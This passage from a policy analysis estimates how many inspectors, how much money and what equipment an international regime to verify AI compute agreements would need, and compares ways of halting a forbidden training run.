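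Dean and Larsen, who helped write Plan A, have since proposed a much lighter scheme in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). AI companies would record what they use their compute for, and a limit on the share that goes to making models more capable would slow progress. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%. They concede that the basic version could not withstand determined cheating, but think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. The scheme would need accountants and auditors on the first day, but would not need data centers in Mongolia. Owners who stopped cooperating would still have all their chips.

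## A worked estimate of the capacity needed on the first day

None of the AI proposals gives a headcount for its inspectorate, but simple arithmetic gives a rough one. Suppose an agreement covers 500 declared sites, each with 10,000 H100-equivalents, though real sites vary enormously in size. Five hundred is near the low end of the 2023 estimate of the number of data centers above 10 MW. Figures without a named source are assumptions.

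### Visiting the sites or living at them

If four inspectors spend five days at each site four times a year, each site takes 80 person-days a year and all 500 take 40,000. That is almost three times as many days as IAEA inspectors spend in the field worldwide. If each inspector is in the field for 100 days a year, the visits need 400 inspectors. A hundred days may be optimistic, and at the IAEA's rough average of 47, the same visits would need about 850 inspectors.

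Resident inspection would take many more people. A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works about 1,700 of them after leave, illness and training. Staffing one post day and night therefore takes 8,760 ÷ 1,700, or about 5.15 people. Two posts per site would allow one inspector from each of two rival governments, or one in the control room and one among the chips. Staffing two posts at each of 500 sites would take about 5,150 people.

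Visiting a site often enough takes more inspectors than stationing them there. With the same teams, v visits a year to one site take 20v person-days, or 0.2v inspectors, while two resident posts take 10.3 inspectors. The two are equal at about 51 visits a year, so a site that needs a visit every week could have resident inspectors instead with about the same staff.

Sites need more frequent visits when the threshold is lower, because a training run can reach it sooner. At 10²⁷ FLOP, a run on 10,000 chips takes years, so four visits a year are plenty. At 10²⁵ FLOP, monthly visits would require 1,200 inspectors. At 10²⁴ FLOP, visits every three days would require about 12,000, more than twice the number of resident posts.

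### What inspection costs next to the chips

Salaries at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, are a reasonable guide to what inspectors would be paid. The OPCW's *Inspector (P-3)*, a job advertisement that closed in February 2026, offered about $8,727 a month, or $105,000 a year. A more senior post in the same division paid $10,501 a month in 2025. With travel, housing, insurance and headquarters costs added, $250,000 a year per inspector is a plausible total. The 400 visiting inspectors would then cost $100 million a year and the 5,150 resident inspectors $1.3 billion.

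$100 million is probably too low, judging by the budgets of real inspectorates. For 2026 the OPCW (2025) set aside €33.2 million for verification and approved 210 inspections of the chemical industry, or €158,000 per inspection. At that rate, 2,000 visits a year would cost €317 million, though this is an overestimate because the €33.2 million also pays for other verification work. The IAEA's safeguards cost about €11,400 for each day in the field, including laboratories and analysts. At that rate, 40,000 days would cost €457 million.

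Even the higher figures are small compared with the price of the hardware. Cankaya values a unit of 256 H100s, with its servers and network, at about $10 million, or $39,000 per chip. At that price, the hardware at the 500 sites is worth about $195 billion. The resident posts would cost 0.7% of that each year, and the visits between 0.05% and 0.3%.

The cost of two posts depends very little on how many chips a site has. It is $2.6 million a year at a site with 10,000 chips and would be about the same at xAI's Colossus 1, which cost about $9.3 billion. So the total rises steeply when the agreement covers smaller sites. The site counts in the table fall within the 2023 ranges, and the middle one is a guess.

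| Smallest site covered | Sites | Inspectors for four visits a year | Staff for two posts | Yearly cost of two posts | Same, as share of the smallest site's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 500 | 400 | 5,150 | $1.3 billion | 0.7% |
| 1,000 chips | 3,000 | 2,400 | 31,000 | $7.7 billion | 7% |
| 100 chips | 20,000 | 16,000 | 206,000 | $52 billion | 66% |

The figures in the visits column are too high for the smallest sites, since one person could check 100 chips in a day. But recruiting 206,000 resident inspectors is unrealistic. An agreement that covers small clusters and requires resident inspectors would have to make owners move their chips into shared buildings, as the MIRI draft proposes. Moving the chips from 20,000 sites into 500 would bring the number of resident inspectors back down to 5,150.

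### Factories, suspicious buildings and the total

The INF Treaty's team of 30 is a useful unit for estimating staffing at chip factories. Thirty people can fill three posts around the clock, with about 14 left for records, equipment and translation. If 15 fabrication, memory and packaging plants each need a team, the total is 450 people.

This estimate assumes 100 challenge inspections a year worldwide, each taking ten people ten days including travel and analysis. That is 10,000 person-days, or 100 inspectors. One OPCW division is responsible for both routine and challenge inspections, and its inspectors are trained for both. In describing its readiness for challenge inspections, the OPCW (2025) listed 11 new inspectors who had finished their initial training. A compute inspectorate could share staff in the same way, but with 24 hours' notice it would need some inspectors who are not already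 away on another visit.

Another 200 analysts could track chips and follow up leads, some of them using satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that such images can show the progress of construction at large sites but not the chips inside a building, and that company announcements do not always match what is on the ground. Tracking construction would help an inspectorate judge how many people it will need next year.

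| Task | With visits | With resident posts |
|---|---|---|
| Declared sites | 400 | 5,150 |
| Chip factories | 450 | 450 |
| Challenge inspections | 100 | 100 |
| Search and analysis | 200 | 200 |
| Total staff | 1,150 | 5,900 |
| Yearly cost at $250,000 each | $290 million | $1.5 billion |

### Finding the people

Recruitment is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Most of the staff could be technicians, who can count chips and read meters, but the inspectorate would need some of these engineers to judge whether training records are genuine. Two hundred engineers would cost $100 million a year at $500,000 each, which the larger inspectorate could afford, and $600 million at $3 million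 each. No international civil service pays such salaries, so governments or companies might have to lend the engineers, and those lent by a company would sometimes inspect its rivals.

Training inspectors also takes time. The OPCW's first course trained 122 inspectors and four assistants, and its second had 79 trainees, chosen from up to 1,500 applications (OPCW 1998). Filling 5,900 posts would take about 48 courses the size of the first.

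People also leave. The OPCW lets inspectors stay for at most seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues think this rule already costs it expertise. In 2024 it published a vacancy titled OPCW's *Inspector (P-4) Rehire*, which suggests that it draws on former inspectors. Over time, the size of an inspectorate settles at

staff = people hired per year × average years they stay

If staff can serve for at most seven years, keeping 5,900 people requires hiring at least 843 a year. An inspectorate that could hire only 500 a year would never grow beyond 3,500.

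### What equipment can replace

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks on large-scale computing: security features inside the chips, taps on the network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They judge that the last three, which rely on people, could give some assurance with little preparation, but that a violator could probably get around the first three until much more research is done.

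Network taps are the best described of the devices. In Cankaya's design, a tap copies the traffic on a cable but passes on only a time-stamped fingerprint of each message, a short code that practically no other message would produce. The owner keeps the messages themselves. Inspectors later pick some fingerprints and ask for the matching data, and a separate, secured computer checks whether the data fit what the owner declared. The owner can also put a second tap on the first to see everything the inspectors receive. This comes close to the filterability that Daley wants.

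| Equipment | What it can show | One-off cost at 500 sites | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and seals | Whether chips have moved | Small | In routine use at nuclear sites |
| Taps on cables leaving the building | Instructions going in and results coming out | Under $20 million | Parts on sale, no complete system |
| Taps on storage links | Which models and data the chips load and save | $0.6–1 billion | Parts on sale, some doubts about signal strength |
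| Taps between chips | Samples of the computation itself | $0.4–2.9 billion | Hardest, and blind to some links |
| Records kept by the chips | Whether a chip took part in an undeclared run | Unknown | Needs chips that resist tampering |

The tap costs are Cankaya's percentages of the $195 billion. The outermost taps are cheap because much less data leaves a data center than moves around inside it. The innermost taps have a serious gap because chips in the same rack increasingly communicate over copper wires, which nobody can tap without the manufacturer's help. Cankaya expects preparations for tapping them to take at least a year. Some of Google's systems link more than 9,000 chips so closely that an entire frontier training run could take place inside one system, and its data would never cross taps placed only between systems.

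Sampling the chips would avoid the problem of the wires. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that each chip occasionally save a trace of the model it is training, so that inspectors could later check a random selection of chips against the owner's declarations. The calculation is the same as for earthquakes under the test ban, but the result is much more favorable to inspectors. If a forbidden run used the 10,000 chips at one site out of five million, checking 2,300 chips would give a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If it used only 1,000 chips, inspectors would have to check 23,000. The method requires that the owner be unable to alter or delete the traces.

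If all three kinds of tap let the inspectorate shrink from 5,900 people to 1,150, it would save about $1.2 billion a year. The taps would cost $1–3.9 billion, so the savings would cover their cost in between ten months and a little over three years. This estimate may be too optimistic, because the IAEA's inspection days did not fall as it installed more cameras and sensors.

None of this equipment could replace the residents today. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, August 2026) described a small group of engineers working on verification technology. Cankaya still lists a working prototype as a next step, beginning with a data center that only runs finished models. David (in Somerville) therefore expects that a pause agreed now would probably begin by shutting data centers down, and that these tools would let them restart.

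### Stopping a run

Halting capacity needs a separate estimate, because the cheapest ways to stop a run depend on the cooperation of whoever is running it.

The fastest method is an order from the operator. OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Every research job needs permission for each request for model output, and the system refuses requests from any job marked as stopped. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, the delay comes from permissions that the system stores briefly, and OpenAI wants to eliminate the delay. If the control system fails or someone tampers with it, it refuses every request. The first stage of training uses existing text and doesn't need this kind of output, so stopping it would probably require a different mechanism.

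This requires almost nothing of an inspectorate, but it fails completely if the host government resists, since the host can order the company to ignore the request. The refusal by default is worth copying in chips that need foreign inspectors' permission to keep running. Baker and colleagues urge caution with tools that both verify and enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of them. But if the host is one of those parties, it could veto its own punishment, as it could under the MIRI draft.

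Cutting the power has a similar weakness, because the host usually controls the grid. The Federation of American Scientists also notes that data centers often have backup diesel generators and sometimes have gas turbines on site. A 10 MW site running on diesel would burn about 60,000 litres a day, or roughly two tanker trucks of fuel. Deliveries on that scale would make a stubborn operator easy to notice, and a government that wants to keep the agreement could easily stop them, but a government that wants the site to keep running could send the fuel itself.

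Guards could try to hold the switchroom. Keeping four on duty at all times would take 21 guards per site and 10,300 at all 500 sites. At $100,000 each, they would cost $1 billion a year. They would only have to keep the host's police out for the few minutes it takes to turn everything off and disable something that is slow to repair. That might work once, but the host would then fix the damage and resume the run from its last saved copy, so the guards would gain days or weeks for other governments to act. Keeping twelve guards on duty instead of four would triple the cost and perhaps hold off an army for a few more minutes.

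An outside force doesn't need anyone at the site. If it took eight precision weapons at $2 million each to disable a data center, disabling ten would take 80 weapons worth $160 million, which a large air force already has in stock. Of these options, only an outside force can physically overcome a determined host, but using one is reasonable only if the host has no nuclear weapons.

| Means of stopping a run | Time after the decision | Extra staff at 500 sites | If the host resists |
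|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's order | Under a minute | None | Fails |
| Power cut | Minutes, or days if generators take over | Very few | Fails if the host controls the grid |
| Guards in the switchroom | Minutes | 10,300 or more | May work once |
| Outside force | Hours to days | None | Works against a weak state, risks nuclear war with a strong one |
| Chip permissions that expire | Up to the length of the permission | Very few | Works if the locks hold, but they are not ready |

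The times in the table start from the decision to act, which may itself take longer than any of them. Suppose inspectors notice a 69-hour run ten hours after it starts, and governments then argue for two days. That leaves eleven hours, which is enough for an aircraft that takes six hours to arrive. If the governments argue for another half a day, the run will have finished before anyone can use even a 35-second switch. Agreeing beforehand on who may give the order would therefore probably save more time than a faster switch.

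### Three ways to begin

An agreement could start with a small inspectorate and enlarge it, start with a large one and shrink it as equipment is shown to work, or start with a small one backed by a reserve that governments have pledged to send. The table shows what each option would cost over five years. The first option adds 400 people a year. The second stays at full strength for three years, then falls evenly to 1,150 people over the next two. The third pays 4,750 reservists $25,000 a year each for training and availability, and the estimate assumes they are never called up.

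| Way to begin | Staff on the first day | Staff cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Small and growing | 1,150 | $2.4 billion |
| Large and shrinking | 5,900 | $6.2 billion, plus $1–3.9 billion for taps |
| Small with a reserve | 1,150, plus 4,750 pledged | $2 billion |

The OPCW is the best precedent for starting large. According to the OPCW's *Preparatory Commission*, a commission prepared for the Chemical Weapons Convention from 1993 until it took effect in April 1997. The commission dealt with details as small as a letter of appointment for inspector trainees and the length of staff contracts, which was three years according to its papers in the OPCW archive. Inspector training began before the convention took effect. If everyone on the second course had qualified, the OPCW would have had about 200 inspectors soon afterwards, compared with about 100 now.

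The OPCW shrank mainly because it finished its largest job, which was watching member states destroy all 72,304 tons of chemical weapons that they had declared, a total given by Ouvry, a maker of protective equipment. According to IDSA's *Preparing For The 4th Review Conference Of The Chemical Weapons Convention*, the OPCW devoted more than 85% of its resources to verification when the convention took effect, and the share later fell below half. It is 40% in the 2026 budget. Under most of the AI proposals, by contrast, existing chips would remain and factories would make more, so a compute inspectorate could shrink only if machines took over the work.

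The OPCW's recent history also shows that an inspectorate can shrink because of budget pressure rather than a reduced need for inspections. Its regular budget fell from €85.1 million in 2024, according to the OPCW (2024), to €82.9 million in 2026, before adjusting for inflation. In its statement on the *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), India objected that the plan for 2026 had only 210 industry inspections, compared with 241 each year before the pandemic. The members approved 241 for 2027, but 32 of them were behind on their dues. Finance ministries would put the same pressure on a compute inspectorate, whether or not its equipment worked.

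The treaty could therefore tie each cut to a test. A team would stage forbidden runs, and the equipment would have to detect them without help from the residents. If it detects all of n staged runs, its true miss rate is below 3/n, with 95% confidence. Thirty detections in a row would put the rate below 10%, and 300 below 1%. A site might drop from two posts to one after the first result and rely on visits after the second. Some visits should continue even then, because real violators may be cleverer than the test team.

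Starting small is easier for governments to accept, and it gives inspectors practice before much depends on them. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes beginning with compute records like those in Dean and Larsen's scheme. Outside auditors would check that the records are true and that no chips are missing from them. These two checks would also be the core of a compute agreement. The inspectorate would later have to grow, but its budget may stay as flat as the IAEA's.

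Reservists lent by governments would be most useful for the search for undeclared sites in the first months, because governments can schedule that work. A reserve looks like the best value on paper, and lending can work, since UNSCOM borrowed most of its inspectors from governments. But reservists may arrive late. In Rwanda, only a tenth of the troops that the Security Council authorised in May 1994 had arrived ten weeks later, and the same share of 4,750 reservists would be 475. Even the Brahimi panel's 30-day deadline is too slow for a training run that lasts a month. Reservists would also need visas and accreditation beforehand, or the host could hold them at the airport.

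The right choice depends on the threshold. At 10²⁷ FLOP, an inspectorate that starts small and grows would probably be enough for sites of 10,000 chips, and the reserve could cover the initial search. At 10²⁵ FLOP, monthly visits require 1,200 inspectors from the beginning. At 10²⁴ FLOP, resident inspectors have to be in place on the first day unless the chips are switched off.

Leaving the chips off is possible but expensive. Suppose only 1,030 resident inspectors are ready when the agreement starts, enough for 100 sites, and the other 400 sites must wait. The hardware at those 400 sites cost $156 billion, and if it lasts five years, the owners lose about $31 billion for each year it sits idle. The 4,120 missing inspectors would have cost $1 billion. Hiring too many inspectors a year too early is therefore far cheaper than hiring too few. But governments will feel the cost of a shortage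 only if unstaffed sites stay off. If they let those sites run while the inspectorate catches up, the shortage will appear to save money.
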